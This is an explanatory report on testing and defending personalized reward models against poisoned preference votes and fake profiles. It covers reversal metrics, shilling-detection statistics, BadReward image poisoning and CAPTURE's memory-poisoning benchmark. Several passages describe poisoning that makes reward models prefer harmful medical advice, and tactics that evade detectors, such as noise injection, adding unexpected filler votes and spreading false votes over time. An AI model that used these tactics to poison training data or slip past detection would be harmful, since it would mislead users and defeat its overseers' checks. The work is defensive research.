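Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, wrote such pairs for an experiment on ordinary reward models. Their harmful answers give plausible but dangerous advice in eight areas, including medicine, money and home repair. They generated the safe answers in a separate pass, because a language model that writes both together tends to contrast them in style, and they matched the two for length and how cautiously they were worded. They also used different language models for the training pairs and the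 test pairs, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to recognize one language model's style instead of the harm.

The test pairs should cover more subjects than the crafted votes do. After training on 1,000 pairs that favored harmful medical advice, one of Puri and Prakash's reward models also preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven areas. A test limited to medicine would have missed most of the damage. Puri and Prakash retrained much of an unpersonalized network, so the effects of a few false votes in a personalized model may not spread as far.

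### Fit clean, unusual and crafted histories

The tester fits the model on at least three versions of the data. The first is clean and contains ordinary honest histories. The second replaces some of these with honest but unusual histories of the same length, and the third replaces the same ones with crafted histories. To test an attack that uses fake profiles, the tester instead adds the same number of accounts to each version, using ordinary accounts in the first, unusual ones in the second and fake ones in the third.

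PRISM is a good source of unusual histories, such as those of people who consistently prefer blunt answers. But such tastes only show if the answers people choose between differ enough. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The same method can give both honest minorities and simulated attackers answers they would vote for.

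Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because chance alone can change a model substantially. In one of Rezk and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the LoRe design had a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points across runs, so a six-point drop in a single attacked run would be weak evidence that the attack worked.

### Measure margins, reversals and spillover

The two basic measures are the change in the average safety margin and the reversal share, the percentage of pairs that the clean model ranks correctly but the attacked model ranks wrongly. They can give very different results, as Puri and Prakash's experiment shows. For comparison, they trained the same reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. These are the results on all 799 test pairs.

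| Reward model | Average safety margin | Standard deviation | Pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.06 | 13.31 | 0% |
| Trained to prefer politeness | 2.98 | 2.26 | 9.5% |
| Trained to prefer harmful medical advice | −2.63 | 2.26 | 87.6% |

Politeness training removed 92% of the safety margin, yet the model still ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly. Most of the drop came from a change of scale, because all the rewards had moved closer together. Dividing each average by its standard deviation gives 2.8, 1.3 and −1.2, which is a fairer comparison. The reversal share can instead understate the effect, because it stays at zero while the margins shrink toward the point where one more vote would reverse them, so the tester should report both measures.

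Spillover needs its own baseline, because any new accounts will change the shared parts a little. For a user u whose history nobody touched, it is

spillover(u) = margin(u, after adding fake profiles) − margin(u, after adding as many honest profiles).

A negative value means the fake profiles lowered the user's safety margin. If 20 users out of 1,000 each lose 2.0 points and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.04. The tester should therefore also report results for the worst-affected users and for those whose histories most resemble the fake ones.

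### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a tester scores 500 pairs for one user. The clean model ranks 480 (96%) correctly, and the attacked model ranks 450 (90%) correctly. These totals alone don't show how many pairs the two models ranked differently.

| | Correct after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 445 | 35 | 480 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
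| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 pairs that changed. If the crafted history had no systematic effect, each of these would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 22.5,

where anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 40 fair tosses is about 1.4 in a million. The estimated loss of accuracy is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 to 8.4.

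The result shows that these two fitted models differ, but it can't show that the crafted history caused the difference, so the tester also needs the repeated clean runs and the honest but unusual histories. McNemar's test measures only the net change. If 20 pairs had changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero and the accuracy would still be 96%, but there would be 20 new dangerous rankings.

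The calculation treats the 500 pairs as independent. Ten variations on each of 50 prompts would contain less information than 500 separate prompts. Scoring the same 500 pairs for 100 users doesn't produce 50,000 independent results either, so the tester should calculate one result per user and study how the results vary across users.

Even if a test finds no reversals, the true reversal rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent pairs is (1 − p)^500. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 60 reversals in 10,000 similar pairs. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no reversals is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no reversals.

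### Look at the answers people would receive

Pairwise accuracy can conceal danger because a system that picks the best of many answers looks for extremes. Suppose 1% of the answers a language model samples for some prompt are harmful, and a manipulated reward model wrongly ranks them above all the safe ones. It ranks everything else perfectly. Only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs contain one safe and one harmful answer, so its accuracy on random pairs would be 98%. With best-of-64 sampling, however, the chance that at least one of the answers is harmful is

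1 − 0.99^64 = 0.47.

The system would return a harmful answer about 47% of the time with 64 samples and 8% of the time with eight. On a test made up entirely of safe and harmful pairs, the same reward model would get 0% right, which is a good reason to build such a test. But pairs in which the model prefers the harmful answer can also exaggerate the danger, since a harmful answer has to beat all 63 others to reach the user. If only 7% of the harmful answers could do that, the system would return one about 4% of the time.

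Personalization may encourage companies to sample more answers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), the best available match to a user's own writing kept improving as more answers were sampled, but general-purpose reward models soon stopped selecting it. A better personalized selector would make it worthwhile to sample large pools of answers, which contain more rare ones.

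Rezk and colleagues measured how poorly a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts behavior. They studied reward-guided decoding, in which the system scores several candidates for each next token (a word or part of a word) by adding a multiple of the reward to the log of the language model's probability. They checked whether this combined score ranked the user's preferred answer first. The reward models that ranked answers best alone were often not the best when combined with the language model. On a data set of summaries, the rank correlation between the two orderings of reward models (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.08 to 0.31.

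The gap was even wider for text that the system wrote itself. Rezk and colleagues had it write titles for research abstracts and compared them with the real titles. LoRe predicted 66% of preferences correctly and an unpersonalized reward model predicted 85%, but when each guided a language model of seven billion parameters, the resulting titles overlapped with the real ones almost equally, scoring 45.97 and 45.96 out of 100. Titles written without a reward model scored 45.46. The unpersonalized reward model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

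These experiments included no attacks or harmful answers and used fairly small language models, but they suggest that a drop in ranking accuracy could have almost no effect on what users read. The best-of-64 example shows that what users read can also change a lot when ranking accuracy barely drops. The tester therefore has to inspect the answers, and the judge should be a person or a model other than the reward model under test. With best-of-n sampling, the tester can easily make a fair comparison by sampling one pool of answers per prompt and having both the clean and attacked reward models choose from it. Any difference in the number of harmful choices then comes from the rewards, and the tester can again use McNemar's test.

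### How the test can mislead

Weak attacks make a reward model look safer than it is. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that older methods of fooling a reward model with altered answers succeeded on at most 19% of test prompts, and on hardly any under a stricter definition of success. A language model trained to find bad answers with high rewards succeeded on all of them. These attacks changed the answers, not the preference data, but testing with a few hand-written histories could similarly understate the danger of crafted votes. A company has full access to its own reward model, so it can search for the most damaging votes within the budget. It should also test an attacker who sees only what users see, since an outsider may be able to do far less damage than an attacker with full access.

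A test can miss manipulation if its harmful answers are too crude, because the clean safety margin will be so large that no realistic history can reverse it. The kind of harm matters too. The model that preferred harmful advice in 87.6% of Puri and Prakash's pairs lost only 11 points on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. A company that relied on that benchmark would have seen a moderate decline and missed the reversal. Including borderline pairs and several kinds of harm makes such a miss less likely.

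Leaving out users who honestly hold minority preferences makes an attack look more distinctive than it is. Without the politeness control, Puri and Prakash might have blamed every reversal on the harmful training data, although harmless training alone produced 9.5%. Likewise, if the model's safety margin falls as much for people who honestly prefer blunt answers as it does for the simulated attackers, the model has a problem that blocking attackers won't solve.

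A test that keeps the model's shared parts frozen can't detect most spillover to other users. Researchers usually evaluate personalized models this way, as Cai and colleagues did with MRM, and it is a fair measure of personalization. But if the company retrains on new users' votes, the test should follow its real retraining schedule and, after each round, remeasure users whose histories weren't manipulated.

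## Statistics that flag fake profiles, and how they carry over to comparisons

If a test shows that fake profiles can change a model's rewards, the company will want to find any among its real accounts. Recommender researchers look for fake profiles by calculating a few statistics for each profile and checking for unusual values. A fake profile has to push one item while resembling many people, and Williams expects profiles designed for this to look very different in aggregate from genuine ones.

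### Disagreement with the crowd

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed one of the best-known of these numbers in 2005. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far a user's ratings lie from the average ratings, and it gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

RDMA(u) = (1 / N(u)) × Σ |r(u, i) − avg(i)| / n(i).

Here N(u) is the number of items user u has rated, r(u, i) is the user's rating of item i, avg(i) is the item's average rating, and n(i) is the number of ratings it has. The sum runs over the items user u has rated.

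Suppose a fake profile rates ten films. The target film has 10 ratings, and the profile rates it 2.5 points above its average. The other nine are filler films with 500 ratings each, and the profile is half a point off the average on each. The target contributes 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 to the sum and the fillers contribute 0.009, so dividing by the ten ratings gives an RDMA of about 0.026. A genuine user who rates ten films with 500 ratings each and is 0.8 points off on each has an RDMA of 0.0016. The fake profile's RDMA is about 16 times as high, even though nine of its ten ratings are closer to the average than the genuine user's.

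The DePaul group that included Williams added two variations. Weighted degree of agreement (WDA) omits the division by N(u). Weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) keeps it but divides each deviation by n(i)² instead of n(i), so rare items count even more.

| Statistic | Fake profile | Genuine user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | 0.026 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| WDA | 0.26 | 0.016 | 16 |
| WDMA | 0.0025 | 0.0000032 | About 780 |

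WDA is useful for detecting longer fake profiles. If the attacker uses fifty common fillers instead of nine, the RDMA drops to 0.006 because the average now includes many more harmless ratings, while the WDA rises slightly to 0.30. But a genuine enthusiast who has rated about 190 common films would also have a WDA of 0.30. A genuine user who loves one obscure film that other people disliked can have a WDMA as high as the fake profile's.

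These scores use the target's average and number of ratings from before the attack. Suppose instead that 50 of these fake profiles have already been added. The target now has 60 ratings, and its average has risen from 2.5 to 4.6. Each fake rating is only 0.4 points above the new average, and the RDMA of a fake profile falls to about 0.0016, the same as the genuine user's. Someone who honestly gave the target a 2, and is 0.8 points off on nine common films, now scores 0.0057, so the detector would flag this person before any of the fakes. A company can avoid this by calculating the averages from older or more trusted accounts, though those accounts may not have rated a new item.

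### Similar accounts and unusual lengths

Fake profiles that follow the same recipe tend to resemble one another. Chirita and colleagues measured this with the degree of similarity to top neighbors (DegSim), a user's average similarity to the k most similar users:

DegSim(u) = (1 / k) × Σ sim(u, v).

Low DegSim values can be suspicious too. A long profile of random ratings has little in common with most users' profiles, and Williams found DegSim informative about random attacks when the fake profiles covered more than 40% of the catalogue. Short profiles of the average, bandwagon and segment types stood out more for being too similar to others. DegSim was least useful for fake profiles about as long as most genuine ones. Williams therefore added a second version that used only the two nearest neighbors and discounted a neighbor's similarity if the two profiles had few rated films in common.

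Length variance compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average number:

LengthVar(u) = |N(u) − average N| / Σ (N(v) − average N)².

The denominator is a sum over all users, so it is the same for everyone and only the difference in the numerator affects the ranking. In Williams's tests this was the most informative statistic for random, average and bandwagon attacks, but that result is an average over profiles that covered from 3% to 100% of the catalogue. Genuine users of the small MovieLens collection rated about 106 films on average, so a profile that rates all 1,682 films is easy to spot, while one with fifty fillers looks like an ordinary user's.

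### Statistics fitted to one attack

Some eccentric people score highly on all of these measures. The DePaul group therefore added statistics designed to detect the pattern of a particular attack.

Mean variance looks for the average attack. It treats each top-rated item in a profile as a possible target and calculates how closely the remaining ratings follow the item averages:

MeanVar(u) = the smallest value, over possible targets t, of Σ (r(u, i) − avg(i))² / (N(u) − 1).

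The sum leaves out t. In the earlier example with Alice, Ben and Cara, the fake profile gave a 5 to both film A and the target film. The variance of the remaining ratings is 3.1 when the detector treats film A as the target, but only 0.08 when it treats the actual target that way, so it identifies the right film. The lowest values for Alice and Cara are about 0.19 and 0.20. The fake profile stands out because it follows the averages too closely, and the calculation also shows which film the attacker wants to promote. To detect demotion, the detector tries the items with the lowest rating instead.

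The filler-target difference is better suited to detecting segment attacks. It is the average of a profile's top ratings minus the average of its other ratings. The detector then subtracts the typical difference among all users. Before that subtraction, a segment-attack profile scores 4, the largest possible difference on a five-point scale, because it gives 5s to the target and the audience's favorites and 1s to everything else. Alice scores 2.67 and Cara 2.75.

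Williams also used target focus, a statistic that compares suspected targets across profiles. An item's target focus is q(i) / Σ q(j), where q(i) is the number of times the detector has picked item i as a possible target. A single profile may fit an attack pattern by coincidence, but coincidence probably doesn't explain a thousand such profiles that share a suspected target.

To compare the statistics, Williams calculated information gain, which measures how much knowing a statistic reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. At an attack size of 5%, information gain can't exceed about 0.276. The filler-target difference reached that value against segment attacks, so it separated fake from genuine profiles almost perfectly. Against random attacks, its information gain was only 0.130. Segment attacks most endangered item-based recommenders, but their standard form is also very easy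 to recognize.

### How well the detectors worked on film ratings

Chirita and colleagues tested their detector on fairly conspicuous attacks. According to Williams, the fake profiles in those tests rated every item and promoted three items at once that had few ratings and low averages. Williams rebuilt the detector and tried it on profiles with a filler size of 3%. It still cut the prediction shift of small average attacks by at least half, but it was less effective against random attacks.

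*Classification features for attack detection in collaborative recommender systems* (2006) proposed training a classifier on statistics like these. The classifier outperformed general detection algorithms when the statistics included some derived from known attacks. Williams trained a similar classifier, using 15 statistics, on half of the MovieLens data with a mixture of fake profiles added, then tested it on the other half with new fake profiles. The segment attack in the training data targeted fans of Harrison Ford and the one in the test data targeted horror fans, so the classifier couldn't detect the second attack just by memorizing the films in the first.

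The classifier easily found random and bandwagon profiles, even short ones. Short average-attack and segment profiles were harder to find. As the number of fake profiles grew, the classifier caught a smaller share of random, average and bandwagon profiles, probably because the fake profiles changed what counted as normal. But it caught a larger share of segment profiles, which are nearly identical to one another. At an attack size of 0.5%, it detected segment profiles very poorly.

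With no attack, the classifier wrongly excluded about 3% of genuine users, and the recommender's average error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, a statistically insignificant increase. This suggests that the exclusions do little harm to overall accuracy, but recommendations could still get worse for people whose tastes resemble those of the excluded 3% without noticeably changing the average.

Other detectors look for groups of accounts. Su, Zeng and Chen, in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, considered a paid group whose members each attack only some of the targets, so two members may have no target in common. Their method calculates how similar the items are, then adjusts each of a user's ratings by adding a share of that user's ratings of similar items. Two accounts that attacked different targets then look more alike if other members have made those targets similar. The method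 groups the accounts by this new similarity and removes the large, tight groups.

In a test on film ratings, removing these groups lowered the average prediction error from 1.088 to 1.049. When each fake account attacked only half of its group's targets, the error fell from 1.085 to 1.047. The fake users all rated the same first 100 films, which would have made them unusually easy to compare. Su and colleagues don't report how many fake accounts they caught or how many genuine ones they removed. Average error is also a poor measure of manipulation, since Lam and Riedl's attacks hardly changed the average error but put many target films in people's top forty.

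Principal component analysis (PCA) can detect fake profiles without any examples of attacks. It finds the few directions along which users' ratings vary most, such as a taste for action films over romances. Genuine users usually lie some distance along several of these directions. Standard fake profiles contribute little to any of them, because their fillers are random or close to average, so the detector ranks users by their contribution and flags those with the least. But someone has to decide how many accounts to flag. If the attacker created 30 profiles and the company removes the lowest 100, at least 70 of the removed accounts will belong to genuine users.

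Neil Hurley and colleagues described a more serious limit in a 2009 abstract for the RecSys session on privacy and security. PCA had performed very well against the standard attacks, but they found that they could create effective attacks that neither PCA nor the other existing detectors detected. A carefully designed statistical detector could still find these attacks. They left open whether any effective attack could be statistically identical to genuine profiles.

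### Profiles altered to avoid detection

The DePaul group hoped that detection would force attackers to use weaker attacks. A profile that departs from the standard patterns should have less effect, so the attacker would need more accounts, and other methods could detect the larger attack.

Williams's own experiments weaken this argument. Noise injection added a small random number to each filler rating, while user shifting moved all of a profile's filler ratings up or down by the same random amount. At low filler sizes, these changes reduced the classifier's detection rate for average-attack profiles by more than 37%. When the aim was to demote a film, the detection rate fell by over 30% for the average attack and over 50% for the random attack. Yet the altered profiles were nearly as effective as the originals in a system without detection. Giving the target a 4 instead of a 5 did little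 to hide either attack.

Combining detection with a simple change to the recommender worked much better. When two users had rated fewer than 50 films in common, Williams scaled down their similarity in proportion to the number they shared. With both defenses, the largest prediction shift from any of these attacks was 0.06 at an attack size of 1%, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender. Williams warned that attacks built around popular films might get past this combination, since many users have rated those films.

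Short profiles are a particular problem for personalized reward models, which may accept a new user after 10 to 20 comparisons. The shortest profiles Williams tested had 50 ratings and were generally the hardest to detect. A comparison also carries less information than a star rating. Profiles written by an optimizer or a language model should be even harder to detect, because attackers can use a detector when designing them, as Christakopoulou and Banerjee did by training one network to recognize another's fakes.

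Spreading an attack over time may help too. Williams tested a detector that divides an item's ratings into three-day intervals and raises an alarm about promotion if an interval's average exceeds

mean + z × (standard deviation / √n),

where the mean, standard deviation and number of ratings n come from about two months of earlier, supposedly honest ratings. With a mean of 3.0, a standard deviation of 1.0, 25 earlier ratings and the usual z of 1.96, the limit is 3.39. If the only rating in an interval is an honest 4, it causes an alarm. The formula allows for uncertainty in the earlier average but ignores how much the average of a few new ratings can vary. Williams treated these alarms only as reasons to look more closely. An attacker who adds a few false ratings among many honest ones may cause no alarm at all.

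### The same statistics for votes between answers

Each of these ideas has a version for comparisons, but we can only infer how well they would detect crafted histories. The main problem is that two chatbot users may never judge the same answers.

The nearest equivalent of RDMA is

D(u) = (1 / N(u)) × Σ d(u, i) / n(i),

where n(i) is now the number of other users who judged pair i, and d(u, i) is the share of them who made the opposite choice. With 500 other voters, d is a good estimate of how unusual the vote was. With three it is very noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer a. Someone who honestly prefers b has about an even chance of facing three voters who all chose a. Counting both sides, about 11% of honest votes would contradict all three other voters. Dividing by n(i) makes this worse, because the noisiest pairs now count the most. If nobody else judged the pair, D can't be calculated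 at all.

That rules it out for PRISM, and CoPL's simulated survey has only about three votes per pair. Community Alignment is more suitable because many of its prompts have at least ten voters. A company could create similar overlap by occasionally asking many users to judge the same pair, which would also improve its estimates of honest disagreement.

A shared reward model can judge votes on pairs that nobody else has seen. The company trains it on many users' votes without telling it who cast them, then calculates each account's average surprise:

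S(u) = −(1 / N(u)) × Σ log P(vote).

With the margin of 1.5 from the earlier example, an expected vote adds 0.20 to the sum and a surprising one adds 1.70. An honest user with 4 surprising votes out of 20 averages 0.50 per vote. A liar who votes against the safe answer 5 times and casts 15 predictable votes averages 0.58, which is barely higher. A user whose 20 votes are all surprising averages 1.70, but might just have unusual tastes. Choi and colleagues' shared model predicted only about half of the votes on pairs where their two groups disagreed, so honest users would look surprising there too.

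Very low surprise can also be a warning sign, like low mean variance in ratings. If people make the expected choice 82% of the time, as the model predicts, the chance that an honest user does so on 15 votes in a row is about 5%. On 100 votes it is less than one in a hundred million. The company could leave out one subject at a time and check whether an account's remaining votes are too predictable, as the mean-variance calculation leaves out one film at a time. The attacker can defeat this check by casting about 18% of the filler votes the unexpected way, which is an easy form of noise injection. User shifting has no equivalent for votes, because raising the scores of both answers by the same amount doesn't change which one wins.

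The reward model used for this check should not be trained on the accounts being checked. Otherwise, a large group of fake profiles would make its own votes seem less surprising, just as the 50 fake ratings were hidden because they raised the target's average.

Measuring similarity directly between accounts also requires them to have judged the same pairs of answers. In the eight-vote version of CoPL's survey, only about one in 400 pairs of users would share even one comparison. Even among accounts that share many comparisons, chance matches are common. Suppose two honest people each make the expected choice 82% of the time. They will agree on about 70% of their shared comparisons, and the chance that they agree on all of 20 is only about 0.08%. But 5,000 accounts form about 12.5 million pairs, so some 10,000 pairs would agree on all 20 by chance. With 60 shared comparisons, almost certainly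 no pair would agree on all of them by chance.

The company can instead compare accounts' user weights, even if the accounts have never judged the same answers. This is more practical with new text, but a design with only a few weights gives many honest people nearly identical ones, so a tight group of accounts may be fake or may just share a common taste.

Checks on prompts and timing don't require users to have compared the same pairs of answers. An attacker who can't write the answers may repeat a prompt until the model gives the one they want. Many accounts that ask nearly the same unusual question and vote the same way would be suspicious, much like profiles that share a target film. But honest users may also send similar prompts, as when students copy the same homework question or thousands of people ask about a news event within an hour. The attacker can also have a language model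 reword the prompts.

A company could detect bursts of false votes by tracking how often users choose the riskier answer on each subject. Suppose people cast 200 relevant votes a week and choose the riskier answer 18% of the time. Twenty false votes in one week raise the share to 25%, above the upper limit of about 23% for ordinary variation at the usual 95% level. Ten raise it to only 22%, so spreading the twenty votes over four weeks would avoid an alarm. A company that tracks 500 subjects should also expect about a dozen to cross the upper limit each week by chance.

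| Statistic for ratings | Version for comparisons | Effect of having few voters per pair |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA, WDA and WDMA | Disagreement with the pair's other voters, weighted by rarity | Very noisy, and impossible to calculate if nobody else voted |
| Mean variance | Surprise under a shared reward model, either too high or too low | Little effect if the model judges new answers well |
| DegSim | Agreement on shared pairs, or similarity of user weights | The first usually fails, while the second still works |
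| Length variance | Number of votes | No effect, but useless if every user answers the same number of questions |
| Target focus | Similar prompts and votes across accounts | Little effect if the company groups prompts by subject |
| Time intervals | Votes for riskier answers on a subject each week | Little effect if the subject gets enough votes |

Most of these checks look for groups of fake accounts, and a person who opens one account to mislead the model about themselves isn't part of a group. If an outsider takes over somebody's account, the new votes may not fit the victim's earlier preferences. But people's tastes do change, and the victim may have cast only a dozen votes before the takeover. If the outsider instead persuades the victim to cast the votes, as in *The Like Trap*, there may be no sudden change to detect.

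### Poisoned pairs that human judges approve

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, measured detection directly on poisoned comparisons, though for image generators instead of chatbots. Their attack, BadReward, makes tiny changes to the better of two images so that it looks almost the same to people but resembles a different concept to the reward model's image encoder. The attack needs no false votes, because people honestly vote for the better image and the reward model learns to reward the hidden concept. In one example, poisoning 2% of the data raised how often a reward model preferred images of strawberries for prompts about fruit from 56% to 100%.

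In a small blind study with 120 such pairs, annotators chose the altered image in 92% of pairs and marked fewer than 1% as abnormal. If more people checked the votes, they would therefore confirm nearly all of them.

Duan and colleagues then tested six automatic detectors. They measured overall performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned pair a higher suspicion score than a random clean pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of clean pairs, and counted how many poisoned pairs it caught.

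| What the detector examines | Method | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the chosen image | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
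| Reward of the chosen image | Z-score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Difference between the two rewards | Z-score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the clean data, allowing for how the clean data normally vary. Isolation Forest measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest of the data. The Z-score detectors flag rewards that are unusually low under a reward model trained on clean data.

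The reward-based detectors, which are the closest to the surprise statistic, did only slightly better than guessing. At a 5% false positive rate, the better of the two caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for guessing. The best detector overall had an AUROC of 0.808 but missed three quarters of the poisoned pairs at the same false positive rate. Even that result may be too favorable. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned and clean images came from different generators, so the detector may have partly picked up differences between the generators.

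These figures don't give the detection rate for crafted preference histories, because ordinary chatbot users can't secretly change the answers they vote on. The votes in this experiment were also honest, whereas false votes are at least sometimes surprising. But the results show that a comparison can mislead a reward model even when the vote is honest, and no check on disagreement with the crowd would catch that.

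Duan and colleagues scored each pair separately. If one account supplied many poisoned pairs, a weak detector's flags could be added up across the account. With the 8.6% and 5% rates, 200 poisoned pairs from one account would produce about 17 flags, compared with 10 for an honest account, a difference of a little over two standard deviations. With 20 pairs, the expected numbers are 1.7 and 1, too close to tell the accounts apart.

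### Most flagged accounts may be genuine

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 accounts are fake, and its detector flags 90% of the fake accounts and 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine accounts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

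Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or about 15%, are fake. If the company deletes every flagged account, it removes more than five genuine users for every attacker. With a false positive rate of 3%, about what Williams found on film ratings, 23% of flagged accounts are fake. For at least half of them to be fake, the false positive rate must be at most about 0.9%.

When an attack is smaller, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Aiolli and colleagues thought that a realistic attack on a large service would be far below 1%. If 0.1% of accounts are fake, the same detector flags 9 fake accounts and about 500 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. With a 5% false positive rate and 2% of comparisons poisoned, about 9% of the best BadReward detector's alarms would be correct, and about 3% for the better of the reward-based detectors.

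A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and the company acts only on accounts that fail both, the two checks together would catch 81 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 25 genuine users, so roughly three quarters of the flagged accounts would be fake. But this assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Surprise under the shared reward model and disagreement with other voters are both high for honest people with unusual tastes, so someone who fails one check will often fail the other. Timing or repeated prompts would make a better second check because they depend less on what a person likes.

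## Telling an attacker from an honest user with unusual preferences

A company that removes unusual accounts may remove the people who need personalization most. In an example from Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want more caveats. An ordinary reward model already suits the 60%, so personalization mainly benefits the other 40%. But disagreeing with the majority also makes them look suspicious on many of the statistics used to detect fake profiles.

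Some personalized models already serve such users badly. *PAFO* reports these accuracies on PersonalLLM's simulated users:

| Reward model | Users with common preferences | Users with rare preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 86.7% | 50.3% |
| GPO, another personalized design | 88.8% | 34.0% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% |

*PAFO* attributes the gap between common and rare preferences to the training data, which contains more votes for common preferences, and more consistent ones. Deleting unusual histories would leave even fewer votes from which to learn rare preferences. The gap isn't inevitable, though, since *P-GenRM* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy on the PRISM data whether every user group counts equally (65.2%) or every sample does (65.3%), even though the groups ranged from 18 to 930 samples.

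Filters for careless or dishonest annotators (people who label data) have the same problem. On subjective tasks, *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spammers' answers are often less random than honest ones. A filter that looks for erratic answers can therefore remove honest minorities and keep a spammer who always clicks "No". *NUTMEG* (2025) does better by separating spam from disagreement that a whole subgroup shares. In its simulations, however, accuracy was lower for the minority, and fell by another 4.22% on average as spam rose from none to 25%. A coordinated group of fake profiles would also disagree with the majority systematically, so this method might classify it as a genuine subgroup.

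### When the attacker imitates a dissenter

An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest dissenter. Researchers have already built similar attacks on recommender systems. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020) copies real people's profiles from one recommender into another. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) generates new profiles that are scattered among the real ones when plotted. A detector struggled to find almost any attacker's profiles in one of the second paper's data sets, though it did better on denser data.

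Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, describe the same difficulty in systems where communities train on their own preference data and share only the resulting changes to the model. A community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could submit indistinguishable changes. They call this a "fundamental identifiability problem", meaning that the data alone can't determine which explanation is true. They support this with an example, not a proof, and their small experiments included no attackers.

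Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit for a related problem. An AI agent that remembers its user's preferences reads a statement that contradicts one of them, and has to decide whether the user has really changed their mind. For any rule that uses a given kind of evidence,

share of false claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the total variation distance between the evidence that genuine changes produce and the evidence that false claims produce. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of observations. Genuine changes therefore fall into the set of observations that a rule accepts at most δ more often than false claims do. If the rule accepts a share f of false claims, it accepts at most f + δ of genuine changes and rejects at least 1 − f − δ, so the share of false claims accepted and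 the share of genuine changes rejected add up to at least 1 − δ.

Suppose 65% of genuine changes happen gradually but only 35% of false claims imitate a gradual change, so δ is 0.3. A rule that accepts only gradual changes accepts 35% of false claims and rejects 35% of genuine changes, for the minimum total of 70%. If the company wants to accept only 10% of false claims, it must reject at least 60% of genuine changes according to the bound, and about 81% if it has only this evidence. When imitation is perfect, δ is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

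Votes alone cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest user whose history the attacker has copied exactly, but exact copying also limits the attacker. If two users have identical histories and the model has no other information about them, it must give them identical rewards, so a single attacker who copies an honest user gets only what that user would have got. To do more harm, the attacker must change some of the votes, which a detector could notice, or create many copies, which makes a rare preference look common. Detection is difficult when honest users would cast the harmful votes too.

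### The CAPTURE experiments

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better a system can do with more evidence. In one example, an agent has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads that the user wants short summaries with no code. The user may have become a manager, or may want brevity only in meetings. The remark may be sarcastic, or an attacker may have put it in a document the agent retrieved.

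CAPTURE extracts such claims and considers them in light of the whole interaction history. It can then keep the old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one setting, replace the old belief, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and the system drops it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Replacing a long-term belief takes at least two high-confidence statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

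The benchmark, D-PREFGUARD, has 2,400 simulated episodes of 12 to 20 turns. Each of its 480 simulated users has one episode in each of five tracks.

| Track | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Nothing changes, so any update is a mistake |
| Genuine change | Preferences change suddenly or gradually, alternate, or differ between settings |
| Harmless ambiguity | The user is sarcastic, makes typos or gives weak hints |
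| Poisoning | False claims arrive through outside content, altered summaries or text the user pastes |
| Conflict with safety | What the user wants conflicts with a rule that applies to everyone |

These results cover 480 episodes from 96 users held out of training. Poisoning counts as successful only if the false claim changes an answer.

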